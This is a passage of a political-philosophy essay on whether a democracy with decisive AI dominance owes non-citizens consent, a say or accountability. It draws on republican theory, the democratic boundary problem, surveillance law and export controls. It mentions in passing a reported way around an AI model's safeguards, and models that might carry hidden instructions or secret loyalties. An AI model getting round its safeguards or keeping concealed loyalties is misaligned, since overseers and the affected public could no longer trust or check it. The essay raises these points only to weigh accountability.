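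Amodei's claim that autocracy is unacceptable could fit any of the three categories, because he says only that "people" cannot accept it. If he means the people who live under it, they may rebel, and others may help if asked. If he means people in democracies, he is proposing tutelage, unless a particular autocracy threatens them.

### When a people cannot free itself

Mill opposed most armed interventions to free a people from its own rulers. He thought people show they are ready for freedom by taking risks for it and learn to value it during the struggle, so freedom won for them by outsiders would soon disappear. This view was too harsh even in 1859, since a massacre can defeat people who value freedom very much.

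But Mill thought outsiders could help when a foreign power was propping up the tyrant. In 1849 Russia sent troops to help Austria crush a Hungarian revolution that had seemed likely to succeed. Mill thought Britain should have threatened to support the Hungarians if Russia intervened. Such help would not disturb the balance of forces within a country, because the foreign troops would already have disturbed it.

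The same reasoning applies to a dictator who depends on surveillance systems from China or from an American company. It might also apply to a dictator who built his own army of obedient robots. Mill expected a people to overcome any force its rulers could raise at home, but in his day that force was made up of people who might change sides. If robots made every uprising hopeless, defeat would no longer show that people did not want freedom enough. This is the best argument for extending Mill's case for rescue to AI-powered autocracy, though it applies only where such repression exists or is clearly about to begin.

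### What would count as consent?

A people under a dictatorship cannot vote freely on whether to accept foreign help, so outsiders have to rely on weaker evidence. In September 2019, tens of thousands of people in Hong Kong marched to the American consulate to ask Congress to pass a law supporting their rights. In local elections that November, pro-democracy candidates won about 57% of the vote and more than 80% of the seats. The march and the vote were good evidence that many people wanted the help the marchers had asked for, mainly sanctions and diplomatic pressure, but not that they wanted American sabotage or a war.

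Exiles are less reliable. Ahmed Chalabi, an Iraqi who had spent most of his life abroad, told American officials before the 2003 invasion that Iraqis would welcome it. When his party ran on its own in December 2005, it won no seats. Mill had noticed the same problem in London, where the Indians who got a hearing were seldom typical.

Surveys can help if people feel safe enough to answer honestly. Erin Baggott Carter and two colleagues showed Chinese respondents lists of statements and asked how many they agreed with, but not which ones. Only some lists included a statement about the Communist Party, so the difference between the average answers showed what share of people agreed with it. They found 50% to 70% support for the party, compared with more than 90% when they asked directly. A large minority may therefore oppose the party, but people who oppose their government don't necessarily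 want a foreign one to undermine it.

*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu breaks off a remark about communism because he worries it won't get past the censors. He then says he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI widely, and especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the best of it. He works for a competitor and speaks only for himself. Still, his post shows that a person can resent censorship at home without consenting to American control of AI.

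### People under autocracy have no voice either

Defenders of democratic dominance can reply that these standards are unfair. As Amodei says of the Chinese people, "they have no voice in the actions of their government." They never consented to the Communist Party's rule, so it seems odd to require their consent before anyone may weaken the party. Leaving the party alone also harms people, particularly if AI is about to make its rule permanent. Mill himself thought that deciding not to intervene could need as much justification as deciding to intervene.

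This reply shows that respecting a people doesn't always mean respecting its rulers, because a dictator cannot refuse help on behalf of the people he is oppressing. But his lack of authority doesn't give outsiders authority over them, just as freeing a hostage doesn't give the rescuer a right to run the hostage's life afterwards.

In medical ethics, doctors may treat an unconscious patient without consent, but only in ways the patient would probably want, and they must ask for consent once the patient wakes up. People silenced by their rulers differ from such patients because many already have opinions about foreign help but cannot safely express them. Outsiders can be most confident that these people would consent to an action when it keeps their choices open. Most people would probably want someone to stop their government from acquiring a police force that could never disobey. It is much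 harder to guess which constitution they would want, or whether they would accept a war to get it.

Waiting for clear consent is risky because, if lock-in happens first, people might never get another chance to give it. The risk depends largely on how soon lock-in could happen. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei now wants to slow the improvement of AI models, mainly so that safety work can keep up. If China slowed down as well, its people would also have more time to act for themselves.

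East Timor is an example of rescue with real consent. Indonesia, then a dictatorship, invaded it in 1975. In August 1999 the United Nations organized a vote in which 78.5% of voters chose independence. Militias backed by the Indonesian army responded by killing more than a thousand people, and an Australian-led force arrived with UN authorization and Indonesia's reluctant agreement. The UN then governed the territory. Timorese leaders soon complained that foreign officials were making the decisions, so even this rescue included some tutelage. But the Timorese elected an assembly in 2001, and the UN handed over power in May 2002.

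## Should foreigners have a say in a dominant democracy?

The United Nations governed East Timor for less than three years and then left. A democracy with AI dominance would have no date for leaving. The United States, for example, has about 4% of the world's people, and the roughly 155 million who voted in its 2024 presidential election were about 2%. If it could impose its will everywhere, the other 96% would have a ruler they could not vote out or otherwise remove, even if it never sent an official to their countries.

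### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit told the online magazine Persuasion that the ancient Romans thought of a free person as someone without a boss, and that their standard example of an unfree person was the slave of a gentle master. Pettit thinks many liberals are wrong to define freedom as the absence of interference, which would make you free if nobody stops you from doing what you choose.

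The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a master who may whip his slaves whenever he likes but almost never does. If freedom is the absence of interference, his slaves are largely free, and one who learns to please him becomes freer still. Pettit and other "republicans" (a school of thought unrelated to the American party) reject both conclusions, because a slave whose life has improved still has a master.

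Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which requires that nobody can interfere in your choices without your permission or control. His *The Globalized Republican Ideal* counts removing an option, penalizing it and lying about it as interference. His rough test of freedom is whether people can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference.

The same reasoning applies to governments. Britain taxed its American colonies lightly, but in 1769 the English scientist and political writer Joseph Priestley argued that a power that could make the colonists pay one penny could also make them pay "the last penny they have." Pettit agrees that even a benevolent colonial government dominates its subjects.

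Critics reply that this argument is really about safety. They say people want to be confident that nobody will interfere with them, and the slave of a reliably kind master has that confidence. If the critics are right, foreigners under a reliably kind democracy would have little to complain about. Republican theorists answer that making the master kinder or reducing his power would make the slave safer, but only reducing his power would give the slave freedom. Kindness is also a poor guarantee of safety when the master is an American president, since the next election may produce a very different one.

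### From persons to peoples

Pettit applies the same idea to peoples. He defines a people as everyone whom a state rules and in whose name it claims to act. A people is free at home if its citizens control the state on terms they all accept. But another state can still dominate that people through military threats, sanctions or exclusion from international agreements. A large company can also do so by threatening to move its factories elsewhere.

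Pettit objects to dominating a state because its citizens then lose control of it, not because he thinks states matter for their own sake. Suppose Kenya's parliament wants to tax foreign AI companies, and the US government threatens to cut off the models that Kenyan hospitals and banks depend on. Kenyan voters can elect a new parliament, but it will face the same threat.

For Pettit, each people is entitled to a limited set of "sovereign liberties", the choices that all peoples can make at the same time without harming one another. Invading a neighbor is not among them, so a democracy that denied chips to an invading army would not be violating anyone's sovereign liberties. He expects peoples to work out the list through long debate and expects an international order to protect it, but a country with a decisive advantage could write the list by itself.

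It is less clear how much this helps people living under autocracies, who make up more than 70% of the world's population by V-Dem's count. *The Domination of States* criticizes Pettit for holding that only a state that represents its people has a valid claim against being dominated. It argues that anyone who dominates an unrepresentative state also dominates its people, at least in their power to give themselves a constitution. For example, even if the Chinese Communist Party has no right to complain about American dominance, a United States that could dictate to the party could also dictate to any government the Chinese people chose in its place.

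### Who are the people?

Giving outsiders a vote is an obvious democratic remedy, but someone would first have to decide which outsiders to include. If only Americans vote on whether to include Kenyans, Kenyans can object that the wrong people voted, but if Kenyans vote too, someone has already decided to include them. The political theorist Frederick Whelan named this the boundary problem in 1983 and concluded that democratic theory cannot solve it, because every vote requires an already defined group of voters.

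Ireland faced this problem after the British general election of 1918. Sinn Féin, which wanted an independent republic, won 73 of Ireland's 105 seats, but only a small minority of the seats in the United Kingdom as a whole and in the six counties that became Northern Ireland. Counting votes could not settle whether the people entitled to decide were those of Ireland, the United Kingdom or the six counties.

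The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that every society should decide for itself who belongs to its people. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, repeats the political scientist Robert Dahl's reply that Britain would then have been a democracy in the late eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, adds that on a view like Schumpeter's, nobody could have demanded votes for women or workers in the name of democracy. So democratic theory must address who belongs to the people, even if a vote can't settle it.

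### Everyone a decision affects

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that divided countries into three groups for exports of advanced AI chips. Eighteen close allies could buy them fairly freely, China and about twenty other countries could buy almost none, and the rest, including India, Kenya, Poland and Switzerland, faced limits. The rule also restricted exports of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before most of it took effect. Poles could not vote for or against either president, so they had no electoral say in the limits or their removal.

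Suppose a dominant United States draws up such a list every year, and the list determines who may buy advanced chips and who may use the strongest American model. One view, the all-affected principle, is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. A teacher in Nairobi would qualify because her school and doctor use the model. So would a patient in Shanghai whose hospital needs the chips, and a voter in Ohio whose employer makes them.

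People in countries with unlimited access would qualify too. Goodin argues that we can't restrict the vote to those whom a decision actually affects, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are. The only way out of this circle is to include everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. The Swiss, for example, would get a vote because next year's list might exclude them. Applying this rule to all decisions would create a single worldwide electorate. Goodin accepts this as an ideal, but thinks it may be politically impossible, and perhaps even wrong to attempt while people's sympathy for strangers is so limited.

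According to the abstract of *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but the principle then can't do its original job of drawing boundaries. The abstract also doubts that everyone should have an equal vote if votes depend on interests. Some philosophers would weight votes by how much each person has at stake. Song observes that Latin Americans might then have more say over American trade policy than Americans. In a vote on the chip list, the patient in Shanghai might outvote the worker in Ohio, but a Chinese general who wanted the chips for an attack on Taiwan would also have a great deal at stake.

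Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, thinks the principle confuses a right to fair consideration with a right to a vote. A selection committee owes job applicants fair consideration because they have a lot at stake, but nobody thinks they should sit on the committee. On this view, the United States must weigh the interests of the teacher in Nairobi when it draws up the list, but she has no right to help write it.

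Miller's comparison relies on our expecting a selection committee to be impartial. The American government would be deciding how much of a valuable technology to share with its competitors and customers, and it would answer only to voters who gain from keeping the advantage. That makes it more like a committee whose members want the job themselves. Its promise of fair consideration isn't worth much unless somebody else can enforce it.

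### Everyone a decision coerces

The main alternative is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to people whom a decision binds or coerces. Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, uses a version of it to argue that no democracy has a right to control its borders alone. His argument has two premises:

1. A democratic state must justify its use of coercion to everyone it coerces, by letting them take part in the decision.
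2. Border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, with fences, police dogs, prison and deportation.

Abizadeh concludes that foreigners are owed a say in how a state controls its borders, but not that all borders must be open. A state could even control its own border if institutions in which foreigners took part had given it that right.

His first premise rests on the value of autonomy, or being in charge of one's own life. He holds that coercion always damages autonomy because it subjects one person to another's will, even if that person still has plenty of good options. His example is slaves whose masters allow them a wide range of choices, which brings his view very close to Pettit's. He also argues that the boundary problem arises only if we assume that a people exists before politics begins. If democracy means that power must be justified to everyone subject to it, the people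 has no fixed boundary.

The chip list would coerce some foreigners directly. American export law already covers many chips made abroad with American technology, so a manager in Taiwan can break it by shipping a Taiwanese chip to China. She would have a claim to a say, as would a trader in Nairobi who might face American charges for buying chips through a third country.

The teacher's claim is weaker, though she may lose much more than the manager in Taiwan. If the United States stops offering its model in Kenya, it withholds something but threatens nobody, just as a baker who refuses to sell me bread does not coerce me. The case changes if Washington offers to restore the model once Kenya votes with it at the United Nations. Washington is then using the model to control Kenya's choices, which Pettit would call interference. The case also changes if Washington stops other countries from supplying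 Kenya, just as a baker would coerce me by threatening every other baker in town.

Kenyans who did get access might want a say in how the model behaves, for instance on religion or sex. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine whether everyone affected by an AI system should help choose its values. They think the most promising argument is that choosing an AI's values for its users might coerce them, but they leave open whether it can. A user who dislikes one model's values can hardly claim coercion if she can switch to another, which may be why Steingrüber and Baum also want safeguards against a monopoly.

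Miller objects to Abizadeh that closing a border only prevents people from doing one thing, which is different from forcing them to do what the state wants. Abizadeh's reply, *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (2010), restates that everyone subject to border controls has a right to take part in deciding them. As Song summarizes the reply, a state coerces people by using force, authorizing its use and threatening punishment. Miller's distinction is reasonable when people have other options. Someone Canada turns away can apply to Australia, and today a Kenyan without American AI can download a Chinese model.

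### The case for a bounded people

Miller and Song both think that democracy needs a stable people with clear boundaries. Song argues that democracy requires political equality as well as a way of counting votes. Citizens need equal rights, which states protect better than any other existing institution. They also need enough solidarity to listen to one another, accept defeat and pay taxes that benefit poorer citizens. Solidarity is harder to maintain among eight billion people than among a few million, and almost impossible if each decision has a different electorate. Voters also need to know which representatives answer to them.

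Song holds that only people in the United States should elect the government that draws up the chip list. American schools or courts would be hard to run if the electorate changed with every question. A worldwide vote would also be hard to hold fairly when most voters live under governments that don't allow free elections.

These arguments support a bounded people, but they don't justify giving that people unlimited power over others. Miller himself says that three things should match: who decides, where their decisions apply and which issues they may decide. When they don't match, a democracy can give more people a vote, apply its decisions to a smaller area or stop deciding certain issues. The United States could therefore reject a worldwide electorate without contradiction, but it would then have to give up much of its power over the rest of the world. Miller recommends something like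 this for laws that reach into other countries. He thinks states should stop making such laws and reach agreements with other governments instead, unless self-defense makes the laws essential.

The United States has sometimes taken that route. The Netherlands restricted exports of ASML's chip-making machines under its own law in 2023, after long negotiations and considerable American pressure. The Dutch government had bargaining power because no other country makes ASML's most advanced machines, while Kenya has nothing comparable to bargain with.

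### When the advantage is decisive

Defenders of democratic dominance could say that American power affects foreigners without ruling them. This is mostly true today. As Miller says, few people outside the United States know which American laws apply to them, and those laws don't shape their lives as their own country's laws do. According to the abstract of *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, a state owes democratic justification only to people subject to its coercion involuntarily and indefinitely. By that standard, France doesn't owe it to a tourist, who must obey French law but can go home.

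With a decisive advantage, the United States could stop Huawei from selling chips and Moonshot from releasing models, and nobody could move to a country beyond its reach. If the advantage were also locked in, foreigners would be subject to American power involuntarily and indefinitely, and so would meet even the narrow condition for being owed a say.

The case is harder if the United States has a decisive advantage but never uses it. Pettit would say that it still dominates everyone else, whereas Miller does not count hypothetical threats as subjection. I think Pettit has the stronger argument, because people adapt to a power they know about. Kenya's parliament, for example, might drop its tax on AI companies before anyone in Washington had heard of it.

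Another reply is that foreigners have their own governments to speak for them. International politics normally works this way, and it fits Song's concern for clear links between voters and representatives. But this arrangement already fails people whose governments don't represent them. For everyone else, its value depends on what their government can do if it doesn't get its way. France could tell American troops to leave in 1966 because the United States was not prepared to fight an ally over it. A government facing a decisive advantage could argue and plead, but it could not make threats or usefully refuse. Pettit's test is whether representatives can talk straight to one another, which is hard when one side can switch off the other's hospitals.

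Miller has suggested elsewhere that people whom a foreign government may coerce could send representatives to address its legislature before it decides. Song doubts that this would satisfy the all-subjected principle, which seems to require that those people at least have an equal say in how they participate. It might still help, because members of Congress would hear from Kenyans directly instead of relying on companies and intelligence agencies to describe Kenya to them, though Kenyans could not vote them out for ignoring what they heard.

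A bloc of democracies would be better than one state in some ways. The United States, the European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand have about 14% of the world's people. With India, the share would be about 31%, although V-Dem classifies India as an electoral autocracy. If every member had to approve the chip list, France or Japan might defend a country that had offended the United States. Outsiders would then be safer than under a single dominant state, but the bloc would still dominate them.

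He is still a slave, though, and most of the world would still have no vote in any member state. If American companies had all the best models and the American government could overpower its allies, the allies would be outsiders too, even if they were treated more politely. A bloc would answer the objection only if other peoples could join on equal terms and had a real share in its decisions. It would then be closer to a world institution than a dominant bloc.

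### Would dominance by an autocracy be any different?

Tomás B. raised this question in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a 2025 post about Chinese and American government control of AGI. He is a citizen of neither country and asked what his life would be like under each. People who favored the United States replied that it has courts, a free press and voters who can change the government's course. These are mostly reasons to expect the United States to behave better, so in the terms of republican political theory they suggest that it would be a kinder master.

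The central point of the objection applies equally to democracies and autocracies. The teacher in Nairobi could not vote out either the American president or the general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party. If she is wronged by having a ruler who doesn't answer to her, she is wronged in both cases.

Unlike a democracy, an autocracy also dominates its own citizens. If the United States dominated the world and remained a democracy, about 4% of the world's people would have a share in controlling the dominant power, whereas almost nobody would if China dominated under its present system. This difference matters a great deal to Americans, but it does not by itself make the other 96% any freer.

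Whether there is a further difference for outsiders depends on what makes power arbitrary, and republican theorists disagree about this. Some say power is arbitrary unless the people under it control it, so a democracy and an autocracy dominate foreigners equally. Others say power is not arbitrary if publicly known rules reliably limit it, whoever made those rules. By that standard, a democracy whose courts enforced limits on what it could do to foreigners would dominate them less than an autocracy whose courts obey the ruling party. Few such limits now protect foreigners outside American territory, and American voters could repeal new ones, but a democracy at least has independent courts that could enforce them.

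A democracy that denies foreigners a say is also open to a charge of inconsistency that an autocracy can avoid. Abizadeh addresses his argument to people who already believe that power must be justified to those under it. An American who believes this about power over people in Ohio needs a reason not to believe it about power over people in Nairobi. Replying that people in Nairobi aren't citizens assumes that power must be justified only to citizens, which is the claim in dispute. A government that rejects the principle for its own people can deny foreigners a say without being inconsistent. This doesn't make its rule any better, but it gives foreigners less to appeal to.

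Such appeals have limited force. Priestley, an Englishman, could publish a complaint in London about the treatment of the American colonies, a freedom that a Chinese critic of Beijing's rule over other peoples would not have. But his complaint did not persuade Parliament, and the colonists had to win their independence in a war, with French help. Neither war nor foreign help would be of any use against a country with a decisive advantage in AI.

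## What accountability would non-citizens be owed?

Foreigners who cannot vote out a dominant democracy might still be able to hold it to account in other ways. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, examine how this can work without a world government. They define a government as accountable if others have a recognized right to hold it to certain standards, judge whether it has met them, which requires information, and punish it if it hasn't. A country that bombs another for breaking a promise may restrain it, but isn't holding it accountable in this sense.

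### Answering to whom?

Grant and Keohane describe two models of accountability. In the delegation model, people with power answer to those who gave it to them. In the participation model, they answer to the people their decisions affect. A national election satisfies both models, because voters choose the government and also live under it. The models conflict at the World Bank. Governments created and fund it, but its projects affect poor villagers who have no say in choosing its managers.

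Under the delegation model, an American president is accountable only to Americans, and a president who served them perfectly might treat Kenyans worse. A Kenyan's claim to accountability has to rest on the participation model. But Grant and Keohane doubt that everyone affected could take part in every decision, since anyone who buys gasoline would then be entitled to join OPEC's deliberations. They instead look for practical ways to limit abuses of power, and identify seven mechanisms that already operate in world politics. The table lists these and adds how well each would probably work against a state with a decisive AI advantage.

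| Mechanism | How it works | Against a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors discipline or dismiss officials | Works if the superiors care about foreigners |
| Supervisory | States oversee an organization, such as the World Bank | Fails, because nobody oversees the dominant state |
| Fiscal | Funders withhold money | Only the state's own legislature can do this |
| Legal | Courts apply the law to officials | Only the state's own courts can enforce their rulings |
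| Market | Investors and customers go elsewhere | Fails if nobody else sells anything comparable |
| Peer | Similar organizations stop cooperating | Fails, because the state has no peers |
| Public reputation | Abuses cost prestige and trust | Works if leaders or voters mind |

Even without superior AI, great powers escape most of these mechanisms. Grant and Keohane find that only peer pressure and reputation consistently apply to them. In 2003 France, Germany and Russia refused to accept that invading Iraq was legitimate, and the United States invaded anyway. The main exception is the World Trade Organization, which can rule against powerful states and let others retaliate with tariffs. But the United States has blocked the appointment of new judges to the WTO's appeals body, so it has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019.

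If one country had a decisive advantage in AI, almost all the mechanisms that might still hold it accountable would be inside that country. Foreigners would need rights that its own courts, legislature and officials were willing to enforce. Europeans have spent more than a decade trying to get such rights against American surveillance.

### How Europeans won a right to complain

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies make American phone and internet companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), a special court approves the general procedures for up to a year, but the agencies don't need a court order for each target. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025, up from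 about 246,000 in 2022. Over the same period, the FBI's searches of this data for Americans' messages fell from 119,383 to 7,413 a year. Congress had tightened the rules for searches about Americans, who can vote in US elections, unlike the foreigners being targeted.

Congress let Section 702 lapse on June 12, 2026, but collection can continue under existing court orders until March 17, 2027 (Sledge 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Congress is now debating whether agencies should need a warrant to search for Americans' messages, but no major proposal would require one for foreigners' messages. Foreigners might still benefit by accident if Congress never renews the law, because the government would then generally have to convince a judge that each target is a foreign power or its agent before collecting messages inside the United States.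 Two senators have already asked the administration to prepare an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

The United States made its first deliberate concession to foreigners after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the scale of its surveillance in 2013. In January 2014 President Obama directed intelligence agencies to respect the privacy of all people, whatever their nationality. His directive limited the use of data collected in bulk to six purposes, such as counterterrorism, and gave foreigners many of the protections that restricted how long agencies could keep Americans' information and whom they could share it with. But a foreigner who thought an agency had broken these rules had no court or official to complain to.

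Europe got more because it could block transfers of personal data. EU law generally forbids companies to send personal data to a country that doesn't protect it about as well as the EU does. In 2015 and 2020, the European Court of Justice struck down two agreements that had let companies send data to the United States, as WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) recounts. Companies such as Google and Meta could hardly do business in Europe without these transfers, so Washington had a strong reason to satisfy the court.

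In October 2022, President Biden ordered agencies to limit surveillance to what was necessary and proportionate, and created the Data Protection Review Court. A German who suspects unlawful surveillance can complain through her own country's privacy regulator. An official in the US intelligence director's office investigates. The complainant can then appeal to the court, whose judges come from outside the government and can order agencies to delete her data. The court tells her only that it either found no violation or ordered a remedy, without saying which, so she never learns whether anyone was spying on her.

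The attorney general decides which countries' residents may complain. The list includes the EU countries, Britain and Switzerland, but not Kenya. A person in Nairobi has the same interest in privacy as one in Berlin, but her government has no comparable bargaining power.

### What a president can take back

The review court rests on a 2022 executive order, which any president can repeal alone, though Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026) notes that the order binds the executive until a president publicly repeals it. A president can also weaken the system without repealing the order. The order relies on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a watchdog that Congress created, to review how agencies handle complaints. In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, two of whom later sued, according to Nextgov's *Judge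 overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). That left one member, too few for a quorum.

In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled that the two removals were illegal. He wrote that unlimited power to fire members would make them "beholden to the very authority" they oversee (The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2025), suspended his order, then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided whether a president could fire members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the data agreement against companies. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that a president could fire them without cause.

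Privacy experts disagree about what that ruling means for Europeans. The Austrian activist Max Schrems, who brought the two successful European cases, runs noyb, a group that wants the European Commission to withdraw from the current agreement. Noyb counts 259 places where the Commission relied on the trade commission's independence. IAPP's opinion piece *Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress mechanism* argues that the review court is unaffected.

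The European courts have not settled the matter either. Philippe Latombe, a French politician, asked the EU's General Court to annul the agreement. The court refused in September 2025, judging the facts as they stood in 2023. Frankfurt Kurnit's *EU General Court Upholds EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* explains that the judges thought review after bulk collection was sufficient and that the Data Protection Review Court provided it. Latombe appealed to the European Court of Justice on October 31, 2025, and the case was still pending in August 2026. Duball's (2026) *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* reports that American and European officials said in November that the agreement was not in danger. Both governments want to keep it, so their confidence is weak evidence of how the court will rule.

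Europeans gained standards and a place to complain, but very little information. Their most reliable protection is still the power of European judges to block data transfers to the United States, which no American president can repeal. This protection depends on American companies needing Europe. If Europe came to need American AI even more, Washington could threaten to cut off access unless Europe let the data flow.

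### Access to Mythos

Europe had much less bargaining power over Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding software weaknesses. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organizations, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. British officials were already testing it, while EU authorities could see almost nothing.

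Anthropic had a good reason not to give everyone Mythos, a model that can be used to break into computers. But Mythos had found weaknesses in software that European banks and governments use, and The Next Web reports that no European institution could see the findings. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesman said the EU would ensure access, if needed, once it gained new enforcement powers in August. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, by the law firm CMS, questioned whether EU law covered a model that its developer kept out of Europe.

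Anthropic said on June 2 that it would add 150 organizations in about 15 countries, including the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to CPO Magazine. Ten days later the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but the company considered the bypass minor. It disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied.

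ENISA lost its access, but some early users, including the American company Cisco, kept the preview version (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). Two weeks after the order, the government let more than 100 "trusted" American organizations use Mythos 5 (The News International, 2026, *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations*). The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) complained that ENISA had spent weeks petitioning a private company before Washington shut the models down with "absolutely no European say at all."

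A company decided which foreigners could use the model, and then a government overruled it. The foreigners, most of them citizens of close allies, had no agreed standard to appeal to, no explanation from the government and no sanction they could impose quickly. If allies can lose access overnight when the American lead is a few months, poorer countries have little reason to expect better treatment from the United States when its lead is much larger.

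### From avoiding harm to sharing decisions

A dominant democracy might owe foreigners anything from basic protection to a share in its decisions. The duty not to harm them is the hardest to deny, because it doesn't depend on who belongs to the political community. It would forbid cyberattacks on hospitals and unlawful killings by autonomous weapons. It would arguably also forbid suddenly withdrawing an AI model that a hospital depends on, just as a surgeon may refuse a new patient but may not walk out in the middle of an operation. The Alien Tort Statute, a law from 1789, lets foreigners sue in American courts for serious violations of international law. But the Supreme Court has largely confined it to conduct inside the United States, and it doesn't remove the government's immunity. For American courts to enforce the duty against the government for harm done abroad, Congress would have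 to extend the statute to conduct abroad and waive that immunity.

A duty to give reasons would be a light burden on the government. People whose choices it restricts can reasonably ask why, and officials who have to answer will find it harder to act on a whim or a mistake. Grant and Keohane suggest a procedure like the one American agencies use for ordinary rules, in which the agency publishes a draft, accepts comments from anyone, including foreigners, and responds to the important ones. But American law exempts export controls from this requirement and from most court review, so agencies don't have to follow it for decisions like the chip list or the Mythos order. Publishing some reasons in full would help attackers, but the government could release a summary at once and the details later.

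Foreigners also need someone to hear their complaints, because general rules go wrong in particular cases and the people they hurt are usually the first to know. Since 1993, people who believe a World Bank project has harmed them have been able to ask an inspection panel to investigate. The panel can't award compensation, but it reports to the Bank's board rather than to the managers who ran the project. Congress could go further by writing the Data Protection Review Court into law, so that a president could not abolish it alone, and by opening it to people from every country and to complaints about AI.

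People can't complain about a secret program or a hidden instruction in a model if they don't know it exists, so complaints are of limited use without outside inspection. The United States has let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its civilian nuclear sites since 1980. As a nuclear-armed state it didn't have to, but it wanted to reassure countries without nuclear weapons that inspections would not disadvantage only their industries. It can still keep inspectors away from anything it considers important to national security. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests American AI models, and institutes chosen by other countries could join it. Governments have reason to fear that inspectors might be spies, since American intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government.

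Sharing decisions is the most demanding duty and the only one that would end domination in Pettit's sense, because the others would give foreigners no control. France accepted shared control over an important source of military power in 1951, when it, West Germany and four other countries put coal and steel under a common authority. Allied troops still occupied West Germany, but the two countries had equal standing in the new authority. A similar arrangement for AI might require the United States to get other countries' consent before cutting off an entire country or disabling its defenses.

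Making decisions jointly is slow and might give repressive governments a vote. These are good reasons to share only a few decisions and to allow an exception for an attack already under way, but they don't justify leaving every decision to one country, which might itself become repressive.

The more power a democracy has, the more of these duties it owes. While the United States is only months ahead, Kenyans can use Chinese models and the Dutch can bargain, so it may be enough to protect foreigners from harm, give them reasons and hear their objections. If the United States had a commanding lead, inspection would matter more, because foreigners would have no comparable systems to show them what American ones could do. If its advantage were decisive, foreigners would have no way of their own to penalize it, and any accountability short of shared decisions would depend on the goodwill of American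 voters and officials.

### Promises that must outlast bargaining power

A democracy could sincerely promise all this while seeking dominance, then break its word once it had achieved it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Suppose a government would gain $10 billion by breaking a promise, but other countries could respond with sanctions costing it $30 billion. The government would do better to keep its promise. If superior AI later reduces the cost of those sanctions to $2 billion, it gains $8 billion by breaking the promise. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal has this weakness, because China would have to accept a promise of noninterference just as it was losing the power to enforce it.

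A democracy might still keep its promises out of conscience or legal obligation, but the people in office may not be the ones who made them. A treaty helps a little because it sets a public standard that courts, journalists and opposition parties can cite. But Congress can override a treaty in American law, and presidents have withdrawn from several without asking Congress, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Other countries can retaliate, but Grant and Keohane observe that this kind of enforcement works among relative equals.

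Shared control of hardware is more promising because it doesn't rely only on goodwill. When the United States stationed Thor nuclear missiles in England between 1959 and 1963, a launch required two keys, and a British officer held one of them. An AI developer could similarly encrypt a model and divide the key among five countries, so that at least three of them would have to agree to unlock it. Chipmakers could also design chips that stop working unless several countries regularly renew their authorization.

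The Thor missiles also show the main weakness of this idea. Britain could veto the launch of the missiles in England but not the use of the far larger American arsenal elsewhere. Other countries' keys would likewise be useless if the United States had enough unrestricted chips. The locks would also have to withstand a government with the world's best hackers and physical possession of the chips. Control over supplies, such as ASML's chipmaking machines, is harder to hack, but chips already in American data centers would keep working for years after deliveries stopped.

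Developers could also build the promises into AI systems, for example by training models to refuse to help disable another country's hospitals and to refuse to train a successor that would help. This could restrain a government even after nobody abroad could punish it. But whoever has the model can retrain it, and foreigners would need deep access to check that the model had no exceptions or secret loyalties.

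A rule protecting non-citizens would be better if the dominant government could change it only with their consent. A rule the government could change alone would not bind it, and making the rule unchangeable would lock in any mistakes in it. AI models could enforce such a rule only if non-citizens also shared control of the hardware. Non-citizens can demand that share only while American companies still need machines, chips and customers from abroad.

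## What do Chinese and Global South critics object to?

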